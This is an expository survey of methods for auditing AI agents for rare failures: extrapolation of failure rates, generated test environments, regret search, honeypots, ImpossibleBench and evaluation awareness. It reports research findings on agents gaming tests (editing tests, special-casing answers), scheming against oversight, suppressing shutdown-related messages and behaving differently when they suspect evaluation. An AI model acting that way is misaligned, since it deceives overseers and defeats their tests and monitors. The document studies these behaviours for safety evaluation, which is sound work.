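*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses a less safe version of the model much as Uesato and colleagues used half-trained agents. In one test, the model writes code to compare two secret passwords, and it fails if the code's running time could reveal information about them. Additional training had made this failure very rare. The researchers reversed the changes this training had made to the model's token probabilities, and continued past the original model until the failure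 was common. They measured the failure rate there and extrapolated back to estimate the safer model's failure rate.

In 37 of 41 tests, the extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method needs about 1,000 labelled replies for failures as rare as one in 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri describe a similar method for Qwen 3 4B in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. But Reichherzer and colleagues found that when failures could take several forms, as in longer pieces of code, the less safe version didn't always reproduce them all. A coding agent that has learned a new way to tamper with its tests could therefore escape detection, just as a humanoid with a new way to fall could.

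### Forecasting from the worst starts

An auditor can also use the worst starts in a small test to forecast the worst in a larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates f(x) for each test query and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln f). It finds that among the most dangerous queries, the score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

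For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has f = 0.01%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has f = 0.1%. On a straight line, the most dangerous in 10,000 would have f of about 0.6%, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 2%. The auditor can make this forecast without ever seeing the behaviour, if they can measure such small probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probabilities that the model gives to specific harmful text, which requires access to more than the model's replies.

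Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. Other forecasts covered how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking answers under different system prompts, and their average error for the worst prompt was about 5 percentage points. Those answers were to multiple-choice questions, so the forecasts may not carry over to what an agent does over a long task.

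The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Even then, a small test can miss a rare type of query with a high failure rate. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method usually overestimates risk, but can underestimate it when the test misses such queries. If one task in 100,000 contains a message saying that nobody will review the code, a test of 900 tasks will almost certainly not include one. The method then fits its straight line only to tasks without the message, and the forecast can be far too low for an agent that reacts to the message.

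## Generating the starting environments automatically

A search for failures needs many starting environments. A few numbers can describe a racing track or a humanoid's pose, but a coding agent starts in a whole software project, and nobody can write thousands of those by hand. Procedural generation, a technique from video games, creates them automatically, using a program called a generator to turn a random seed or a list of parameters into a complete starting world.

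CoinRun, a simple platform game built to test how well trained agents generalise, generates each level from a seed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the agent starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The same seed always produces the same level, so an auditor who finds a failure can recreate its start from the seed alone.

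Even a simple generator can make an enormous number of environments. The maze generator in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) places walls, a goal and the agent in 169 cells. If it may use any number of walls, it can build about 5 × 10^54 different mazes. For a coding agent, the parameters might include the difficulty of the task, the number of tests that contradict the specification, and the message that appears after each failure. The auditor has to choose a generator and a way to search its output, instead of writing each test.

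### Mazes that defeat a good agent

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that had to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes. On average, the agents did as well as people. The researchers then searched for the maze layouts on which the agents did worst, and found surprisingly simple mazes where the agents failed to find the goal.

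Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe a search of this type as derivative-free optimisation, which needs only the agent's scores on the worlds tried so far. An auditor with start-only access can therefore use it without the training records that a learned failure predictor requires. Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure probability, but the search did. The failure probability was close to 1 in those mazes and low in most others, so whether the agent failed depended far more on the start than on luck.

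The agents still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls, so the mazes' complexity alone doesn't explain the failures. An auditor could simplify a software project in the same way, deleting files and instructions one at a time and rerunning the agent to see which ones affect its behavior.

Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures carried over to other agents, including some with very different architectures. An outside auditor who can run the audited agent only a few times might therefore search for bad starts using a similar agent, then try the worst ones on the audited agent.

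Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) studied two other games in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a neural network to compress the worlds from a handmade generator into short lists of numbers, then searched over those numbers. In a game where four agents harvest resources, the average reward was 0.61, but the search found one world with a reward of 0.05 and another with 0.92. In a racing game, the worst track gave 0.13 and the best 0.99.

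A low score isn't always the agent's fault, however. Resources in the harvesting game grow back faster when others are nearby, and the search reached 0.05 by spreading the resources out, which would probably reduce any agent's harvest. The racing result is better evidence of a fault in the agent. When the researchers trained new agents on tracks likely to cause crashes, the crash rate fell from 11% to 4% and the reward fell by only 5%, so many of the original crashes were avoidable.

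### Regret as a search signal

An auditor can tell whether a low score comes from a weak agent or a harsh world by comparing it with the best possible score in the same world. The difference is called regret. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) used regret to generate worlds for training agents.

In unsupervised environment design, a developer supplies an environment that has free parameters θ, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm chooses their values to suit the agent's current policy. The simplest algorithm, domain randomisation, picks the values at random and rarely produces anything as structured as a maze. A minimax algorithm picks the values that give the agent the lowest score, which it can do easily by walling off the goal.

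Regret avoids this problem, but the best possible score is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent:

regret(θ) = U_θ(second agent) − U_θ(first agent)

Here U_θ is the total reward in the world with parameters θ, with later rewards counting for less. Each round of training has four steps:

1. A third network, the adversary, builds a world. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then the walls one by one.
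2. Both agents play several episodes in that world.
3. The algorithm subtracts the first agent's average score from the second agent's best score.
4. The adversary and the second agent receive this regret as their reward, and the first agent receives its negative.

If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents score zero, so the regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing. Because faster solutions score higher, the adversary gains most from the easiest world that the second agent can solve and the first can't. As the first agent improves, the adversary has to build harder worlds.

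Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that a person had designed. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for minimax training and 0% for domain randomisation. On a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. These results measure how well the agents learned, not how many faults the generator exposed. PAIRED also keeps changing the agent, while an audit holds its policy fixed. An experiment with a simulated hopping robot is more relevant to auditors. Once a minimax adversary could push the robot at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, so an auditor who searched this way would learn only that a strong enough push stops the robot from hopping.

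PAIRED's estimate of regret can be too low or too high. A maze that is solvable but too hard for both agents scores zero. If both agents reach the goal in half of their episodes by luck, comparing the second agent's best score in four episodes with the first agent's average gives a regret of about 0.44, even though neither agent is better.

An algorithm can also reuse worlds that were useful earlier. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), stores levels and scores them by regret, which it estimates without a second agent. In some rounds it tries a new random level, and in others it replays a stored level, makes small edits to it and scores the result. An auditor can modify starting conditions in the same way without training the agent. If a coding agent edits its tests in 2% of runs from some start, the auditor can change one detail, rerun the agent,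 and keep whichever version leads to test edits more often. This works only if the rate changes gradually as the start changes, so it would not work for behavior triggered only by an exact password.

### Behaviour that only hopeless tasks bring out

An auditor who ignores unsolvable worlds may miss the behaviour they are looking for, even though a training algorithm should ignore those worlds because an agent can't learn to solve them. Suppose the auditor tests an honest, more capable agent alongside the invented coding agent, which edits its tests in 30% of episodes that reach five failures. An honest solution scores 1, minus 0.1 for each failed attempt, and anything else scores 0.

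| Task | Capable agent's score | Audited agent's score | Regret | Episodes with test edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Hard, solved after three failures | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0% |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

A search for high regret would select the hard task, on which the agent never edits its tests. It would find the test editing only if the generator could make a task that the capable agent solves and the audited agent fails five times. If the score counted passes with edited tests as successes, regret on the impossible task would even be negative.

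The contradictory tasks in ImpossibleBench have no honest solution, so a search by regret would discard all of them, along with all the cheating that Zhong and colleagues observed. Auditors can avoid this by searching for starting environments that often produce the behaviour they are studying, but they should still record whether each task was solvable.

### The coin at the end of the level

A search signal can't help if the generator never produces an environment that would reveal the behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. They could still avoid obstacles but pursued the wrong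 goal, which the researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

The original generator varied the obstacles and difficulty widely, but it always put the coin at the end of the level. An agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right therefore behave the same on every level, and an auditor learns no more about the agent's goal from a million levels than from one. Once the generator can move the coin, a handful of levels is enough to expose an agent that runs to the right instead of seeking the coin.

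A little variety in training can prevent it. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the corner of a maze, the agents kept relying on the cheese's location until it could appear over quite a large area. So even if a developer says it randomised the goal's location in training, an auditor can't assume that the agent learned the right goal.

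Regret is a good signal for finding levels that expose goal misgeneralization. On a level with the coin in the middle, an agent that seeks the coin scores 10 and one that runs past it scores 0, so an algorithm that maximizes regret, like PAIRED, would favour such levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes training on this principle to reduce the problem. The generator must still be able to move the coin.

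An agent that ignores the moved coin might instead be trying to run to the right or to reach the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall, and it did so all 114 times it reached one. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour.

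They also trained an agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. To reveal this, a generator has to vary the number of keys, not just the positions of objects.

Separating features takes few tests once somebody has listed them. Suppose a generator switches each of ten features on or off at random, with equal probability. A world separates two features if one is on and the other is off, so each world has a 50% chance of separating any given pair. Ten worlds will separate all 45 pairs with a probability of at least 95%. A behaviour that needs one exact combination of all ten features is harder to find, because that combination appears in only one world in 1,024 on average. But listing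 the features is the main difficulty, because people don't think to list two things separately when they have always occurred together.

Coding tasks have a similar pair of goals, since passing the tests and meeting the specification usually require the same code. ImpossibleBench separates the two with tests that contradict the specification, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

### Environments written by language models

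A hand-coded generator varies only what its programmer chose to vary. Many recent agent tests instead rely on a language model, which can invent a company, its files and a set of tools from a short description.

The method in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) is close to a conventional generator. It takes a domain and a type of misconduct, either misplaced loyalty or self-preservation, and produces an initial state and a list of possible actions. A model writes a story in which getting the job done conflicts with a safety rule, then adds evidence such as logs, emails and code. A checker confirms that the parts are consistent. *The Shadow Self* (2026) also builds its scenarios in stages, because a single long prompt with many detailed constraints produces worse scenarios.

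Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) needs only a description of one behaviour. It generates many scenarios and measures how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. Petri instead takes scenarios from the user and scores many behaviours at once, according to Anthropic. Bloom's scores correlated strongly with the researchers' own judgments and reliably distinguished ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. This is good evidence that generated scenarios can detect behaviour an auditor knows how to describe, but it doesn't show that they reveal behaviour nobody has thought of.

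### Checking that the generated tests work

Language models make mistakes when they write environments, and a broken tool can look like a fault in the agent. In *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), a program made 200 versions of an online shop from a single original. Tests found no bugs in the tools of 96.0% of them, compared with 86.7% for versions of an airline's system. An environment without bugs can still differ from the one that was intended. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) therefore checks whether a generated game works and compares its structure with a version written by people, after matching the names of players, states and actions.

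People can also review the scenarios directly. *PropensityBench* (2025) includes a human review of the whole benchmark, which checks that every scenario offers tools for both an acceptable and an unacceptable way to do the task. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had two people rate 160 of its 960 automatically expanded scenarios for realism, correct labelling and the quality of the tools. Of their 320 judgments, 307 (95.9%) were passes.

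That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a scenario could pass with three ratings of 3 out of 5, which meant "acceptable". The two reviewers also never agreed that a scenario was bad. They gave 13 failing judgments in total, each on a different scenario that the other reviewer passed. Their overall agreement of 91.9% is about what two people would reach by failing scenarios at random at the same rate. The review suggests that few scenarios were obviously broken, but it doesn't show that the reviewers could reliably identify the ones that were.

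Repairing environments can also remove the behavior an auditor wants to find. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assemble training environments from reusable parts. When an environment fails, for example because an application lacks a tool the task requires, they repair the faulty part wherever it appears. One round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%. If the invented coding agent worked in environments like these and failed five times in every unsolvable one, the repairs would cut its rate of test editing from about 8.5% to 3.5% without any change in the agent. Auditors should keep some of the broken environments and report their results separately.

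### Counting what the tests cover

Researchers often measure diversity by how little the environments overlap. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, the shops had an average Jaccard distance of 0.976 between their sets of tools. The distance between two shops is 1 minus the fraction of their combined tools that both have. Two shops with 20 tools each and one in common would have a distance of 0.974. But CoinRun shows why such a figure can mislead. Two hundred shops could have almost no tools in common, and the agent could still be told in every one that someone will review its work.

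Other measures count specific items that the tests cover. Li and colleagues describe methods that track which tool categories and function combinations the tests use, and another that takes random walks through a map of how tools depend on one another.

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts the points where a customer-service agent should check something before going on, such as asking for confirmation before cancelling a booking. The paper's tool, AgentEval, talks to the agent, maps how the conversations unfold, and writes tests for each point on the map. Each test replays the conversation up to that point in a new session, with a language model playing the customer, so the test resembles a scripted world more than a fixed prompt.

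The tests covered an average of 38.8 to 46.0 distinct checks per agent, and 87% to 97% of the tests of ordinary workflows were valid. The map helped somewhat, since a language model that saw only the earlier conversations covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer checks. A test can cover a check without finding a fault. The agents had few real faults, so Lin and colleagues planted some to measure detection. The false alarm rate was 3% to 7%, which matters more when faults are rare. If 5% of tests raise a false alarm and 1% expose a real fault, five out of six alarms are false.

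### Outside the generator's range

A search cannot find a failure that depends on something its generator cannot produce. Everett and colleagues' network learned from worlds that a handmade generator built, so their search could hardly go far beyond that generator's designs. A language model can in principle write almost anything, but it may write some situations too rarely for an auditor to see them.

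*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) measures what existing benchmarks leave out by deriving safety rules from a benchmark, generating new test cases, and checking how many unsafe patterns the rules fail to cover. In two environments, this uncovered rate rose as the number of cases increased from 10 to 100, then levelled off. The paper takes this as a sign that generating more cases gradually approaches broad coverage, but the rate would also level off if the generator had started to repeat itself. With the original CoinRun generator, for example, the rate for ignored coins would stay at zero however many levels were generated.

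A common statistical estimate has the same weakness. If 20 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is roughly 20/1,000, or 2%. That 2% covers only kinds of failure the generator can produce.

An auditor can use a second generator to estimate roughly how many kinds of failure have been missed. Suppose one generator finds 40 kinds, another finds 50, and 20 of these are the same. If the two generators are independent and every kind is equally easy to find, there are about 40 × 50 / 20 = 100 kinds in total, of which the auditor has seen 70. Two language models trained on similar text will probably overlook many of the same failures, so the true total is likely to be higher.

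Real incidents are a better check because they don't depend on what a generator tends to write. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested 24 models, combined scenarios from Bloom and Petri with handwritten ones based partly on documented incidents. For each known incident, an auditor can also check whether any setting of the generator would recreate it. If none would, the auditor knows which parameter to add.

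## Language-model agents tested by changing only the task setup

An auditor can change a test environment's adjustable settings independently and measure which ones affect an agent's behaviour. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models this way for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. They changed only the task setup, so an auditor limited to setting the starting conditions could run the same study.

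Each of the 11 environments gives the agent an office job and an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning an action that the people in the scenario wouldn't want. One agent sorts Slack messages for a chief executive and could hide a message that recommends discontinuing the agent. Another filters email and could mark as spam a report of an AI copying itself out of the company's systems. A third reviews transcripts from copies of itself and could recommend deployment even though the transcripts show cheating.

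The researchers varied 12 factors and implemented nearly all of them in every environment. They call six of the factors strategic because these affect whether unsanctioned behaviour would help an agent pursuing its own goals.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the agent a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| Whether that goal conflicts with what people want | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
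| Whether someone plans to replace or restrict the agent | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its written reasoning is private | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

Järviniemi and colleagues concentrate on changes in behaviour because the rate of a behaviour in a single scenario has too many possible explanations. If an agent interferes with its own shutdown in one scenario, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that it could have led the agent to do almost anything. If the auditor removes the threat of shutdown and keeps everything else the same, only the first explanation clearly predicts less interference.

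### Measuring effects as odds

For each episode, the researchers drew the value of every factor at random, independently of the others. They collected 628,653 episodes and fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c_1(F_1) − … − c_12(F_12)))

Here F_i is the value of factor i, c_i is the effect of that value, and b is a baseline for each model and environment. Each factor multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by exp(c_i). If an agent misbehaves in 5% of episodes, its odds are 1 to 19. A factor that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises the rate to 7.3%, and a second such factor raises it to 10.6%.

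Odds measure changes in rare behaviour better than percentage points do. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5.2 and the second by about 1.2.

The formula assumes that each factor has the same effect regardless of the other factors. If having a reviewer made an agent edit its tests more often under a deadline and less often without one, the two effects could cancel out and the regression would show no effect from the reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues tested for a few such interactions involving whether the action would work and found none significant.

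They also checked how much of the starting conditions' influence the formula captures. For a few pairs of model and environment, they ran each set of starting conditions 30 times to get a rough estimate of its f(x). On average, the regression with extra environment-specific factors explained about half of what the setup could explain. The version with only the 12 factors often explained much less. In one case, they think the missing influence was which transcripts the agent happened to review, which neither version included as a factor.

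### Goals matter, and so do instructions

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each group improved the regression's fit. Suppose the strategic factors improve it by 60 units on their own, the non-strategic factors by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 units if they enter the regression first and 50 if they enter after the non-strategic factors. The average is 55 of the 100 units, so their share is 55%.

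The real share averaged slightly over half, and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend as models became more capable. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a plain-language account of the study, notes that other factors might have given a different split. The roughly even split therefore depends partly on which factors the researchers chose to vary, and the individual factors are more informative than the split.

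The largest effects came from goal instructions, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, and instructions about acting independently. The two goal factors each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. In separate regressions for each of the 253 pairs of model and environment, goal factors increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases where they had a significant effect. Threats and private reasoning had less consistent effects, and the effects of human review were less consistent still.

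Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference to how often the agents took it. In one version of an email task, for example, the user was due to meet the recipient later that day, so withholding the email would achieve nothing. An agent that cared about the outcome should have withheld it less often in that version. Järviniemi and colleagues take the small effect as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. But they had made this factor subtler than the goal conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs, and they don't know whether the agents noticed it.

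Some of the behaviour counted as unsanctioned can also be interpreted more charitably. In one environment, a user asks the agent to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when there was no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often asked the user for clarification instead, which counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent. In the environment with transcripts of cheating, many models recommended deployment after failing to read them all.

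When the researchers left out the four most ambiguous environments, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflicts shrank sharply for the more capable half of the models. The direction of the effects stayed as consistent as before. So the study gives good evidence that goals push agents towards unsanctioned behaviour, but not of how large the effect is for the more capable models. The full data also suggested that more capable models are more sensitive to goal conflict, but that trend depends heavily on the chip-purchase environment.

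UK AISI's account concludes that the results support the view that earlier, one-off incidents partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious and says it provides no direct evidence on such questions. The paper's reading seems better, because so many of the cases could be confusion or reasonable caution.

### How a search can produce its own result

In the first versions of these environments, the researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour. They revised the environments until it appeared, in some cases after about a dozen attempts. Even then, GPT-5 showed none in 10 of the 11 environments. Across all models, 21% of the recorded episodes contained unsanctioned behaviour. That figure reflects the revisions and which pairs the researchers sampled most, so it doesn't estimate how often agents misbehave at work.

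Revising a setup until it produces the behaviour can also lead an auditor to a false explanation of the behaviour, a problem that Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose that one wording in 20 makes a coding agent edit its tests in 20% of episodes, that the other 19 never do, and that deadlines have no effect. An auditor who suspects deadlines writes one setup after another with a deadline in it, and stops at the first that produces test edits. To test the suspicion, the auditor then rewrites that setup without the deadline. The new text is effectively another random wording, so its expected rate of test edits is only 1%. The auditor sees the rate fall from 20% to about 1% and wrongly concludes that the deadline caused the edits.

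The researchers reduced this risk by testing each revision on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They kept revisions that raised the average rate across combinations, instead of tuning one combination they expected to be the worst. In the example, the auditor would judge each wording by its average rate with and without the deadline, so neither version would have an unfair advantage.

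The protection is incomplete because the random combinations favoured conditions expected to cause trouble. There was a goal conflict in 75% of episodes, and the unsanctioned action would have worked in 85%. More of the feedback used to revise the setups therefore came from those conditions, which could exaggerate their effects. An auditor could avoid this by revising the setups on one set of wordings and measuring the effects on another.

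The comparisons between factors are probably still valid despite the problem, as the researchers argue. But the absolute rates are not reliable, and the precautions can't show that the comparisons hold in more natural settings, because every environment in the study was selected for misbehaviour.

### Prompts written to provoke and prompts from real products

Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) varied the agent and its environment in four realistic settings to look for scheming, in which an agent pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users, for example by protecting itself from replacement or acquiring resources. Without special prompting, the rate of scheming was close to zero, except that Gemini 3 Pro Preview schemed in 3% of episodes in one setting.

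The researchers then added short passages to the agent's instructions. Passages they had designed to encourage agency and goal pursuit could produce high rates of scheming, but passages from the prompts of real agent products rarely did. An auditor who reports only the first result shows that a permitted starting condition makes scheming likely, but not that users are likely to create that condition.

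Small changes to the setup could also lower the high rates sharply. Removing a single tool could reduce scheming from 59% to 7%. More oversight sometimes increased scheming, by up to 25%, which fits the weak consistency that Järviniemi and colleagues found for human review. This sensitivity to the setup makes failures harder to find, because an auditor may see little scheming from a start very similar to the worst one. The auditor can also infer little from one setup's rate about another setup with slightly different tools.

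### An opportunity without pressure

Another approach is to give the agent a normal task that offers an opportunity to misbehave. In computer security, a honeypot is a system that defenders set up to attract attackers. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents working on Google's own alignment research code. In one task, the agent reviews a series of changes, including an upgrade to a monitor that looks for scheming. An agent trying to avoid detection could find an excuse to reverse the upgrade, which the task itself gives it no reason to do.

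The researchers tested three Gemini models without planting any weaknesses in the code. Their summary, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, reports that none of the models schemed without special prompting. Ten prompts encouraged the agent to think about its own situation or to pursue goals. When the agent had no hidden goal, only two of these prompts led to any scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

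A clean result means little if the test can't detect scheming. To check this, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hidden goals, such as winning legal personhood for language models, and prompts that encouraged agency. The model then schemed more often on all the honeypots than it did in the ordinary condition. This shows that the tasks offer usable opportunities to scheme and that the graders can recognise at least some sabotage. It doesn't show that the test would catch every schemer, because an agent that acquired a goal in training might be more careful than one that had just read about it in its instructions.

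Someone still has to find suitable tasks in real code. *AutoHoney* describes a pipeline that automatically creates honeypots in production codebases, which would let an auditor try many more.

A honeypot wouldn't expose the hypothetical coding agent, which edits its tests only after five failures. The honeypot gives the agent a chance to cheat, but the agent can do the task honestly, so it never fails five times.

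### Tasks on which honest work always fails

ImpossibleBench builds such triggers into the starting conditions. Zhong and colleagues took self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench, then had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways. The one-off version changes a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3, so that it contradicts the specification. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different result, so the tests also contradict each other.

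For SWE-bench, they ran the altered tests against the known correct fix and against code with no fix, and removed any task that either one passed. That left 349 tasks in each version. They couldn't check the 103 LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those have no standard solutions.

If an agent passes a truly impossible task, its code violates the specification, so the auditor can count violations without interpreting the agent's intentions. When instructed to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

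Counting passes also catches cheating methods that a search for edited test files would miss. Some agents wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. Others wrote code that counted how often the test had called a function, so that it could return different outputs for the same input. GPT-5 once created an object that compared as equal to any text. Claude models mostly edited the tests. When Zhong and colleagues asked other models to spot the cheating from transcripts, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

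An agent that keeps working honestly on these tasks fails repeatedly on its own, so auditors don't have to give it a history it wouldn't have produced and might find strange. But only agents that haven't yet cheated successfully reach a fifth failure, so it is hard to tell how the failures affect them.

For example, suppose an agent cheats on 40% of its attempts at half of the tasks and on 2% of its attempts at the other half, and that failing has no effect on it. It cheats on 21% of first attempts. By the fifth attempt, most of the tasks with the 40% rate have dropped out, and the overall rate is about 7%. An auditor could wrongly conclude that failure makes the agent more honest. This is one reason to randomise what the agent reads after a failure, as Sawarni and colleagues did.

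Cheating rose only from 33% to 38% when agents could resubmit, which also suggests that the tasks and models differ a great deal. If each attempt had carried an independent 33% chance of cheating, three attempts would have brought the total to 70%.

### What the impossible setup leaves out

Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task when the original task was easier. They suggest that agents need to understand a complicated project even to take a shortcut in it. An auditor who made tasks harder to provoke cheating could therefore see less of it.

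The wording of the instructions affected cheating much more in the short problems than in the large projects. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, although both prompts prohibited modifying the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change of prompt reduced its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%.

The original setup also gave agents no easy way to give up. When the researchers told agents that they could submit a particular phrase to ask for human help and end the episode, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The original figures for the two OpenAI models therefore measure how often they cheat when they have to keep submitting, and could greatly overstate how often they would cheat in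 a product with a button for asking for help.

When agents couldn't see the tests, they almost never passed an impossible task, but they also solved fewer ordinary ones. When they could read the tests but not change them, their performance on ordinary tasks recovered, and they could still cheat by other methods. An auditor who tests an agent with read-only tests would therefore learn little about whether it edits tests when it can.

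### Whether the agent takes the start as real

Even carefully chosen starting conditions can mislead the auditor if the agent recognises that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this recognition, known as evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Suppose an agent edits its tests in 20% of the episodes it believes are real work, and never when it recognises an evaluation. If it recognises 30% of the auditor's episodes as evaluations, the auditor measures a rate of 14%, which is too low but still alarming. If it recognises 95% of them, the auditor measures 1%. Evaluation awareness can therefore do limited damage to an audit when it is occasional but make it nearly worthless when it is almost universal.

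Järviniemi and colleagues estimated how common this suspicion was in their own study by searching the models' written reasoning where it was available. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed some suspicion in 30% of the transcripts they checked. It was convinced in only about 5%, and considered the possibility in the other suspicious transcripts. The share with any suspicion ranged from 2% in one of the Slack environments to 69% in one of the workplace email environments. The few apparent cases in models other than Claude were ambiguous or false alarms.

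The causes of suspicion were harder to predict than those of unsanctioned behaviour. The researchers expected long, explicit descriptions of threats and goal conflicts to make the Claude 4.5 models much more suspicious, but these descriptions at most roughly doubled the odds of suspicion. Subtler factors, such as whether anyone would review the agent's actions, had effects of similar size. An auditor who removes the most dramatic part of a scenario therefore may not remove the suspicion.

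Some published alignment tests tell the model to reason inside a tag named "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING", and researchers had suspected that models learn to behave differently when they see the tag. The study found that the tag had a small effect on the most capable models.

Agents don't always behave better when they suspect a test. In the honeypot tasks, Gemini models were more likely to scheme when they assumed that the test measured their ability to scheme, or that the tester expected them to try to preserve themselves. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating the effect of suspicion on unsanctioned behaviour in their own study, but the data didn't provide strong evidence either way.

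How often a model writes that it suspects a test is a lower limit on how often it recognises one, since it can recognise a test without saying so. Researchers get an upper limit by showing the model a test transcript beside a real one and asking which is real. The model can recognise the test more easily this way than during a task, because it knows that one of the two is a test. The honeypot researchers reported low evaluation awareness in their environments, but they hadn't tried the paired comparison, which one of them expected to give higher numbers.

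### More realistic setups

An auditor with internal access can try to suppress evaluation awareness in the model's activations, but an auditor who controls only the starting conditions has to make the test resemble real work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how much real materials help. Petri's auditing model normally invents the target's instructions, tools and code, but in this study it was given a library of real ones to copy or adapt.

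They tested this with five scenarios in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. A judge then compared each audit with real sessions of Claude Code. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the audit as more realistic, so an audit it couldn't distinguish from real work would score 50%. The real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge also described the audits as "too clean" much less often.

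The auditing model in this experiment still had Petri's usual mid-episode access, but an auditor who could set only the starting conditions could supply the same materials and let the tools run for real.

Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring about older, less realistic audits, but the experiment could have missed a large effect, because with 50 audits in each condition and a cheating rate of around 20%, a difference would have to be at least about 16 percentage points to be statistically significant. Kissane and colleagues also note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is doing real work, and audits with a 32.8% win rate may not make it that certain. When they repeated the experiment with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheating rose slightly, within a wide margin of error.

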